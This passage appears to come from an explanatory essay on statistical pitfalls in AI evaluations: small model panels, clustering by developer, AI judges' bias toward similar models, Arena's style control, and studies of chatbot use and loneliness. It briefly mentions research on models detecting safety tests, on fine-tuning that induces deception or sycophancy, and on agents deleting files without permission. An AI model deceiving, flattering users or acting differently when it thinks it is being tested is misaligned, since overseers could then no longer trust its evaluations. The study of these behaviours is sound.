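Comparing models from one developer avoids this difficulty. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models handle human rights problems in people's daily lives, more capable models from the same developer were hardly safer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. Two Google models scored about 0.6 points higher than a smaller Google model on capability and at most 0.11 higher on avoiding harm.

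### From seven models to eighteen

Among Wang and colleagues' first seven models, those that were better at recognising safe records on R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm, which suggested a trade-off. The rank correlation was −0.64, but it was +0.02 with 18 models. Chance variation in small samples can explain the change without a hidden factor. When the researchers drew random sets of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

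A standard approximation for the smallest correlation that a study of *n* independent models can detect 80% of the time is

tanh(2.8 / √(*n* − 3)),

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. For 18 models this is 0.62, the same figure that Wang and colleagues give, and for seven it is 0.89. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 would take about 85 models.

Small panels also exaggerate the associations they detect. With 19 models and one covariate, a partial correlation has to exceed 0.47 to be significant. If the true value is 0.3, any significant positive estimate will be more than 50% above it.

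The correlation of 0.72 is the largest of the nine adjusted correlations in the table, and the largest of several estimates is usually too high. Its *p*-value of 0.0005 would remain significant after a correction for nine comparisons, but it was calculated as if the models were independent. Two models lacked AgentHarm scores. Wang and colleagues tried every combination of possible scores for them, and the partial correlation stayed between 0.46 and 0.78, but with the least favourable scores the 95% interval ran from −0.22 to +0.90. The correlation is probably not just chance, but its size is very uncertain.

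Other results weakened as the panel grew. Capability correlated at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks among the original 21 models, but at only −0.16 among all 40. For the 19 new models alone, the correlation was +0.07. The intervals are too wide to tell whether newer models behave differently or the first estimate was partly due to chance.

### Why related models count for less

The formula for the smallest detectable correlation assumes that each model provides independent information. But models from the same developer have much in common, and some are modified copies of others. Adding five near-copies of a model to a panel would increase the sample size by five but provide almost no new information about how two traits are related across models.

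In an extreme example from *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture descend from six separately trained base models. Tests on the models' weights can distinguish related from unrelated pairs, so an analyst can check open models for shared ancestry.

Distinct models from the same family or provider can resemble each other. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers, such as the name of a vegetable, and compared their unusual answers. For 56 of 93 models, the most similar model came from the same family, compared with about 43 expected if family made no difference. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same provider express more similar values than models from different providers.

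The loss of information depends on how strongly both variables cluster by developer. The variance of an estimated correlation grows by a factor of roughly

1 + (*m* − 1) × *d*₁ × *d*₂,

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the shares of variance between developers, and *m* is the number of models from the same developer, counting the model itself and averaged over the models in the panel. For the 19 models behind the 0.72, *m* is about 3.4. With shares of 0.36 and 0.57, the variance grows by half, so the 19 models provide about as much information as 13 independent ones. The smallest detectable correlation rises to about 0.7.

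To allow for this, Wang and colleagues calculated their interval by resampling whole developers instead of single models. For each resample, they drew eight developers at random, with repeats allowed, included all the models from each, and recalculated the partial correlation. The interval, 0.17 to 0.97, is wide because there are only eight developers.

Comparing models from the same developer avoids the clustering but leaves even less data. Six developers had between four and eight models in the expanded panel. Capability correlated with resisting jailbreaks at +0.67 for Anthropic, +0.64 for OpenAI and +0.80 for Alibaba's Qwen models, but at −0.40 for Meta, Google and Mistral. The last three had only four models each, so a correlation of −0.40 could easily arise by chance.

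### AI judges and similar models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether AI judges give higher marks to models that resemble them, even among equally accurate models. They had 39 models answer 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, once as multiple choice and once in free text. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers.

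Goel and colleagues measured similarity from the multiple-choice answers. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so they subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For example, two unrelated models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions agree on the right answer 64% of the time and on the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so chance agreement is about 65%. If two models with this accuracy agree 75% of the time, their similarity is 0.28.

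The judges' marks correlated with similarity at 0.84 on average. After adjustment for multiple-choice accuracy, the partial correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. They were at least 0.60 for the four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters and mostly below 0.46 for larger judges, though a 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model had 0.65. The lowest, 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B, had a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.60.

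A hidden common cause could explain far more here than it could for AgentHarm. The obvious candidate is the quality of the free-text answers. Better answers should get higher marks from a judge, and better models also resemble the judges more, because capable models tend to make the same mistakes. Multiple-choice accuracy is only a proxy for the quality of the free-text answers.

We can calculate from the published regressions how reliable accuracy would have to be as a proxy. For the judge Qwen2.5-7B, the regressions imply correlations of about 0.93 between marks and accuracy, 0.92 between marks and similarity, and 0.87 between accuracy and similarity. By the rule for the sign of a corrected partial correlation, the whole adjusted association between marks and similarity could be spurious if accuracy's reliability were 0.93 × 0.87 / 0.92 = 0.88 or less. The limit is about 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B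 and 0.93 for Qwen2.5-72B.

A reliability of 0.88 is high, but multiple-choice accuracy might well be less reliable than that. Goel and colleagues found that multiple-choice and free-text accuracy ranked most models similarly, but instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models were better at free text than their multiple-choice results suggested. Five of the nine judges come from those two families. A Qwen judge that gave Qwen models higher marks than their multiple-choice accuracy warranted might therefore have been right.

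If this were the main explanation, the Qwen and Gemma judges should have larger partial correlations than the others. Their average is only slightly higher, at 0.55 compared with 0.51. This flaw in the covariate therefore probably explains little, but there could be others. Goel and colleagues also had five judges mark the free-text answers with the correct answers in front of them. Adjusting for those marks instead would be a better test, although all five judges were also among the nine in the study.

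A real effect of similarity is also plausible, but it need not involve favouritism. A judge that doesn't have the correct answer is likely to approve mistakes it would have made itself. The similarity measure counts these shared mistakes, so the design almost guarantees some association between similarity and undeserved marks.

The published intervals treat the 39 models as independent, but the models belong to far fewer families, so the true intervals are probably wider. The nine judges marked the same answers, and eight of them came from three families, so their results are not nine separate replications. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established causation. To do so, they would need a way to make a model less similar to a judge without making it less capable.

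A second adjusted claim concerns training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the strong model improved less when the two models were more similar, with a correlation of −0.85. Adjusting for the difference in accuracy between the two models reduced this to −0.35. If that difference correlates equally strongly with similarity and improvement, measuring it with a reliability of about 0.90 or less would be enough to explain the remaining correlation.

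Later work on judges avoids the problem by comparing the marks that different judges give the same answer. In *Who Judges Matters*, judges from four families made 9,312 comparisons. The usual measure of bias, how much a judge supports its own family compared with the other families, correlated at 0.95 with the quality of the family's answers. By this measure, Qwen looked strongly biased (0.160) and Yi looked unbiased (−0.004). When the researchers instead compared how much different judges supported the same family, Qwen and Yi had the same bias, 7.6 percentage points, and the other two families had biases of 3.4 and 8.4 points.

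Judges also predicted text from their own family more easily. Adjusting for this reduced the family effect by 61%, though familiarity may be the mechanism behind the effect rather than a confounder. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) made a similar comparison for medical answers and found that judges ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than other judges ranked the same answers. The judges may again have been approving their own mistakes.

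### Other adjusted claims from 2026

*Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) is a good test of the arithmetic because its covariate is unusually strong, although it is not about safety. The benchmark has 13 tasks, and the mean correlation between scores on two tasks was 0.66 across 45 models. Adjusting each pair for a model's average score on the other 11 tasks reduced the mean correlation to 0.09. If a single factor produced all the correlations equally, adjusting for 11 proxies would leave a correlation of 0.66 / (1 + 11 × 0.66) = 0.08. One imperfectly measured ability could therefore account for most of the remaining correlation.

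Seven pairs of closely related tasks had an average partial correlation of 0.38, which is far too high for that explanation. The other 71 pairs averaged 0.07. A partial correlation of 0.07 in this panel would give an evaluator no reason to think that the two tasks share anything beyond general ability.

Safety behaviour can correlate with capability much more strongly than it did in Wang and colleagues' jailbreak test. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) scored 24 models on 37 behaviours related to alignment, meaning how well a model's conduct matches what people intend. The behaviours correlated with one another at 0.54 on average, and the general factor behind them correlated at 0.72 with capability in the 19 models that had capability scores.

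The researchers point out that this leaves nearly half of the variance in the alignment factor unexplained. If each behaviour has the same loading on that factor, adjusting for a perfect measure of capability would lower the average correlation between two behaviours from 0.54 to 0.36. Something else, possibly developer practice again, would still connect them. But with only 19 models, the correlation of 0.72 has an interval from about 0.40 to 0.88, so capability might explain much less of the factor, or most of it.

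Some studies adjust for a much weaker covariate. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested how well open models distinguish safety tests from real use. Models that were better at this were less resistant to changes in how a request was framed, for example as hypothetical or as part of a test. The correlation was −0.79, and −0.77 after adjusting for the number of parameters. Nayan and colleagues describe the relation as independent of model size.

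That is a fair description, but it does not rule out capability as a common cause. The adjustment changed so little that size must have been only weakly correlated with the two traits, at about 0.3 if it was correlated equally with both. A model that doesn't understand the framing of a request may ignore it and so look resistant, and it will also be bad at recognising tests. Instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, could influence both traits. Within a model family, it improved the detection of tests by 0.05 to 0.17 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07. Adjusting for instruction tuning would be more informative than adjusting for size.

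*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) used an experiment as well as adjustment. It fine-tuned models on data meant to cause bad behaviour, such as making up facts or giving in to a user who is wrong. Fine-tuning can also make a model less capable, and a less capable model may get facts wrong without any change in its tendency to deceive. Larger losses of capability tended to go with larger increases in bad behaviour, but only weakly (correlations of −0.04 to −0.27).

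The researchers therefore paired each model with a control that had similar training and a similar change in capability, but no examples of the bad behaviour in its training data. The measured shift towards bad behaviour averaged 0.261 in the models and −0.023 in their controls. Capability changed by about the same amount in both groups, so capability loss can't explain a gap that large.

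## Adjusted associations in large logs of AI use

An evaluator with a panel of models has few rows but can adjust for capability with benchmarks that measure it fairly well. Interaction logs can contain millions of rows, but their covariates are usually things that software can record easily, such as an answer's length and formatting, the user's language and the topic. Whether a user likes an answer, or feels lonelier after a month of conversations, probably depends more on how good the answers were and what the user needed from them. Length and topic are weak proxies for both. Logs therefore resemble Press's drug survey more than they resemble panels. Press considers only surveys of people, so the comparison with logs is an inference.

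### Significance with a million rows

With *n* independent rows, the chance error in a partial correlation is about 1/√*n*, and an estimate is significant if it exceeds 1.96 times that. A true partial correlation of *c* therefore has an even chance of reaching significance at

*n* = 3.84 / *c*².

The last column of the table is for the earlier case in which one hidden factor gives every pair of variables the same correlation, here 0.1. By the formula for that case, lowering the spurious partial correlation from 0.1 to *c* requires adjusting for 1/*c* − 10 covariates.

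| Partial correlation | Share of variance explained | Rows for an even chance of significance | Covariates needed to lower a spurious 0.1 this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 384 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.25% | about 1,500 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | about 38,000 | 90 |
| 0.002 | 0.0004% | about 960,000 | 490 |

An analyst with a million rows would need roughly 500 covariates before the spurious association was significant less than half the time. A weaker factor reduces the problem only slightly. If a trait and an outcome each have a loading of 0.3 on the factor, and the log has ten covariates, each with a reliability of 0.1, adjustment lowers the spurious correlation from 0.09 to 0.045, which is still likely to be significant with as few as 2,000 rows.

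An analyst should therefore expect statistically significant results in a large log whether or not the trait affects the outcome. The size of the association is more informative. A partial correlation of 0.002 is negligible for most purposes, whatever its cause. A partial correlation of 0.3 could not come from the weak factor just described, so anyone who attributes it to confounding has to suggest a stronger factor.

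Rows from the same person also carry less information than independent rows. The ChatGPT and Gemini histories described at the start contain about 395,000 conversations from only 2,626 people. For a claim about a fixed characteristic of the user, such as age, the sample size is at most 2,626. Suppose instead that differences between people account for 20% of the variance in each variable, and that each person had 150 conversations. By the formula for related models, the log then carries as much information as about 57,000 independent conversations, which is still enough to make a correlation of 0.01 statistically significant.

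### Style control on the Arena leaderboard

Arena turns users' votes into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, a logistic regression in which each AI model has a coefficient β for its strength. The log-odds that the left-hand answer wins are β(left) − β(right). Because Arena draws the two AI models at random, neither is systematically more likely to get easy prompts or generous users. The unadjusted ranking therefore comes from a randomized experiment on which models users prefer.

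But users may prefer a model for its long, neatly formatted answers rather than for being right. In 2024 many people were puzzled that the small GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that then ran the leaderboard, explains the adjustment that Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang made in response, known as style control. It adds four covariates to the regression:

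log-odds = β(left) − β(right) + γ₁*z*₁ + γ₂*z*₂ + γ₃*z*₃ + γ₄*z*₄.

The *z*s are the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of lists, headers and bold passages. LMSYS divides each difference by the sum of the two counts, so a gap of 20 words counts for more between short answers (0.33 for 20 words against 40) than between long ones (0.02 for 500 against 520). It then normalises the results to make the coefficients comparable. Dubois and colleagues had already added a length term to AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares the answers.

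| Covariates in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If normalising gives each covariate a standard deviation of 1, as it usually does, a length coefficient of 0.249 means that an answer one standard deviation longer wins 56% of the votes between equally strong models. The coefficient for lists falls by nearly three quarters when length is added to the regression. Answers with lists presumably tend to be longer, so without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists partly reflects length. The length coefficient may in turn reflect something that nobody recorded.

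The next table shows how the adjustment changed the overall rank of some models. Models can share a rank.

| Model | Unadjusted | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to joint first after adjustment. The choice of covariates made a good deal of difference to some models' ranks. Claude 3 Opus gained eight places from adjusting for formatting but only two from adjusting for length, even though length has by far the largest coefficient.

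The adjusted ranking is meant to show which model users would prefer if the answers had the same style. But the model determines how long its answer is, so length is one of the ways the model affects the vote. Arena assigns models at random, but it does not randomize the length of their answers. A correct adjustment requires the effect of length itself on votes, which the regression can only estimate from answers that happened to differ in length.

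The regression gives each model its own coefficient, so it mostly compares battles between the same models in which the length difference varies. This prevents a model's general quality from distorting the estimate, but differences in quality between individual answers can still distort it. LMSYS acknowledges that a step-by-step explanation may make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better.

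Suppose voters don't care about length, and the length coefficient of 0.249 arises only because a model's better answers tend to be longer. If a developer pads every answer by one standard deviation of length, the votes stay the same, but style control lowers the model's score by 0.249. That is about 43 points on an Elo scale, where 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one. A model whose answers are longer by the same amount because they explain more would also lose 43 points, so the adjustment would remove credit for substance.

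Style control can also remove too little. Adjusting for length and three kinds of formatting does not account for flattery or a confident tone. Arena's later adjustment for tone has the same problem as its adjustment for length, since a positive tone may go with better answers. Developers can also train models to win votes, which could raise a model's score through any aspect of style that the regression leaves out. Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard's statement that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customised for human preference.

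A more basic objection is that style may be part of quality. Numbered steps are easier to follow than the same steps in one long paragraph, and a user who votes for them isn't making a mistake. Arena now agrees, writing in *Factuality in the Arena* (July 2026) that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do". Its deeper worry is that a stylish answer can hide errors.

Arena has begun measuring factual errors directly. Its software extracts claims that can be checked on the web, and AI search agents estimate the probability that each is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins on factuality. Arena has labelled more than two million claims from about 170,000 battles, and found that factuality correlates only weakly with votes across models. Users can switch to a ranking that gives factuality a weight of 25%.

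A factuality score measures one part of quality far better than length does, though it misses others, such as whether an answer addresses the question. An analyst could add the difference in factuality to the style regression. If the length coefficient fell, some of the apparent effect of length would be due to accuracy. The coefficient might also rise, because long answers have more room for errors.

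Arena still uses style control, and its *FAQ* describes the ranking model as extended for it. But according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard switched to the unadjusted regression by default in August 2025 because style had different effects there. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from battles it had inserted into ordinary chats. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one the user had been talking to, so Arena added a covariate for each bias. Adjustment is safer for these biases than for style because Arena knows exactly which answer was on the left and which company made each model.

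### Emotional conversations and loneliness

Results on voice chatbots differed between usage logs and a trial. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, first analysed 398,707 ChatGPT conversations from late 2024. It used 25 automatic classifiers, run by a language model, to detect signs of emotional use such as loneliness, affection or pet names. Most of these signs were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text.

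This was a raw comparison, and adjustment might not have helped much, because ChatGPT did not collect basic information such as users' gender or their experience with AI. By the E-value formula, a hidden confounder would need a relative risk of at least 5.4 with both voice use and emotional signs to explain even the threefold difference. What the user wants to talk about could easily be that strong a confounder, since someone who wants comfort may well prefer to speak and is very likely to say something emotional.

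In the trial, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They found no clear evidence that voice led to more emotional signs, and the chatbot's messages showed more of these signs in text than in either voice. Phang and colleagues infer that people who seek emotional engagement choose voice.

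That is probably a large part of the explanation, but the trial was also less natural than ordinary use. Participants couldn't choose their voice, many had to discuss set topics, and nearly 70% had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 1,558 did not complete the study. If people dropped out for different reasons in different groups, the groups were no longer comparable. It is somewhat reassuring that the nine groups ended up similar in size, with an average of 109 participants and a minimum of 99.

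In both the logs and the trial, the heaviest users showed more signs of emotional dependence. This is weaker evidence of a causal effect than it seems, because the researchers did not randomise how long people used the chatbot. In the trial, time spent using it correlated at −0.217 with the change in how much people socialised. Someone who falls out with friends halfway through the month may see fewer people and talk to ChatGPT more, and adjusting for how sociable people were at the start would not remove this confounding. The robustness value is about 20%, which means that a confounder explaining a fifth of the variance in both chatbot use and the change in socialising could account for the whole correlation.

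The trial's results on wellbeing have a related problem. With usage time held constant, people assigned to either voice reported less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than people assigned to text. But the assigned version may influence how long people use it. Among the tenth of participants with the highest usage, the most common condition was the engaging voice with no set topic. If the engaging voice leads people to use it for longer, then time is a step between voice and wellbeing, and heavy users of text may differ from heavy users of voice in ways that random assignment had balanced. Comparing all participants by the version they were assigned, without adjusting for time, would avoid this problem.

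On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the trial but also socialised less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so its results can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change.

Studies from 2026 show a similar contrast. In a survey reported by 404 Media, which questioned more than 2,000 people every three months for a year, higher chatbot use was linked to greater loneliness. The laboratory that ran the survey also ran an experiment in which people exchanged daily messages with either a random stranger or a supportive chatbot. Messaging the stranger reduced loneliness over time, but messaging the chatbot did not (Petrova, 2026). *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes another trial, in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness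 or human relationships.

The survey result may mean that lonely people turn to chatbots, or that chatbots make people slightly lonelier and the trials were too small or too short to detect it. With 183 people in two equal groups, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. In a survey of 2,000 people, a correlation of 0.044 is statistically significant, and that corresponds to a difference of only 0.09 standard deviations between two equal groups. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower wellbeing through less contact with people. "Through" implies a causal chain, but someone who was already withdrawing from other people could show the same pattern.

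### Randomising what logs only record

In a randomised experiment with 400 people, the typical chance error in a correlation is 0.05. Confounding that leaves a spurious correlation of 0.05 in a log causes an error of the same size. With a few thousand people, the experiment would usually be more accurate than that log, even if the log held a million conversations.

Arena runs experiments on a much larger scale, with 128,244 sessions in one week. In each session, a user gives an agent real work. Arena randomly assigns the agent's main model, then records outcomes such as whether the user marks the task as a success (*Agent Arena*, June 2026).

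Random assignment protects only comparisons that include every session. Two of Arena's first five measures were how well a model responded to a user's correction and how quickly it recovered from a failed command. Both used only cases where something had already gone wrong, and whether something goes wrong depends partly on the model. A strong model may fail mainly on the hardest tasks, where recovery is difficult, and so look worse than a weak model that fails on easy ones. In September and October 2026, Arena redefined both measures to also cover cases where nothing went wrong. Arena said it made the change because the old versions gave models no credit for avoiding mistakes.

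Arena also published an Alignment Index in October 2026, which compares 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions on failures such as deleting files without permission. If the sessions are spread evenly, each model has about 3,300, enough to distinguish a failure rate of 5% from one of 7%. But a claim that models with fewer such failures also do better on some other trait would have only 27 data points, one per model. It would therefore need the same caution as any other correlation across a panel of models, however precisely Arena had measured each one.

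Researchers could test the effect of length on votes by rewriting one answer in a longer and a shorter version that make the same claims, then asking users to choose between them. If the coefficient of 0.249 is the effect of length itself, a version one standard deviation longer should win 56% of the time, and about 500 votes would usually be enough to detect that. A result close to 50% would mean that the association in the logs comes from something else that varies with length. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

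It is hard to change an answer's style without changing its substance. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) warns that style instructions have side effects, so it is safer to rewrite a finished answer than to ask the model for a short one. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave raters deliberately flawed answers, and the raters preferred those with factual errors to those that were too short or ungrammatical. This suggests that length itself matters to voters, although a very short answer may also leave out something they need.

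Experiments on votes cannot show whether users are right to prefer a certain style. Researchers would need to measure another outcome, such as how well people carry out a task after reading a randomly chosen version.

To test whether heavy use harms people, researchers would have to randomise the amount of use, for example with daily time limits, and include a group without a chatbot. Phang and colleagues think that platform users should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional wellbeing, so the results would apply most directly to people willing to take part. A simpler option is for a company to check its existing logs to see whether people who later took up voice mode were already having more emotional conversations in text. If they were, voice can't have caused that earlier difference.
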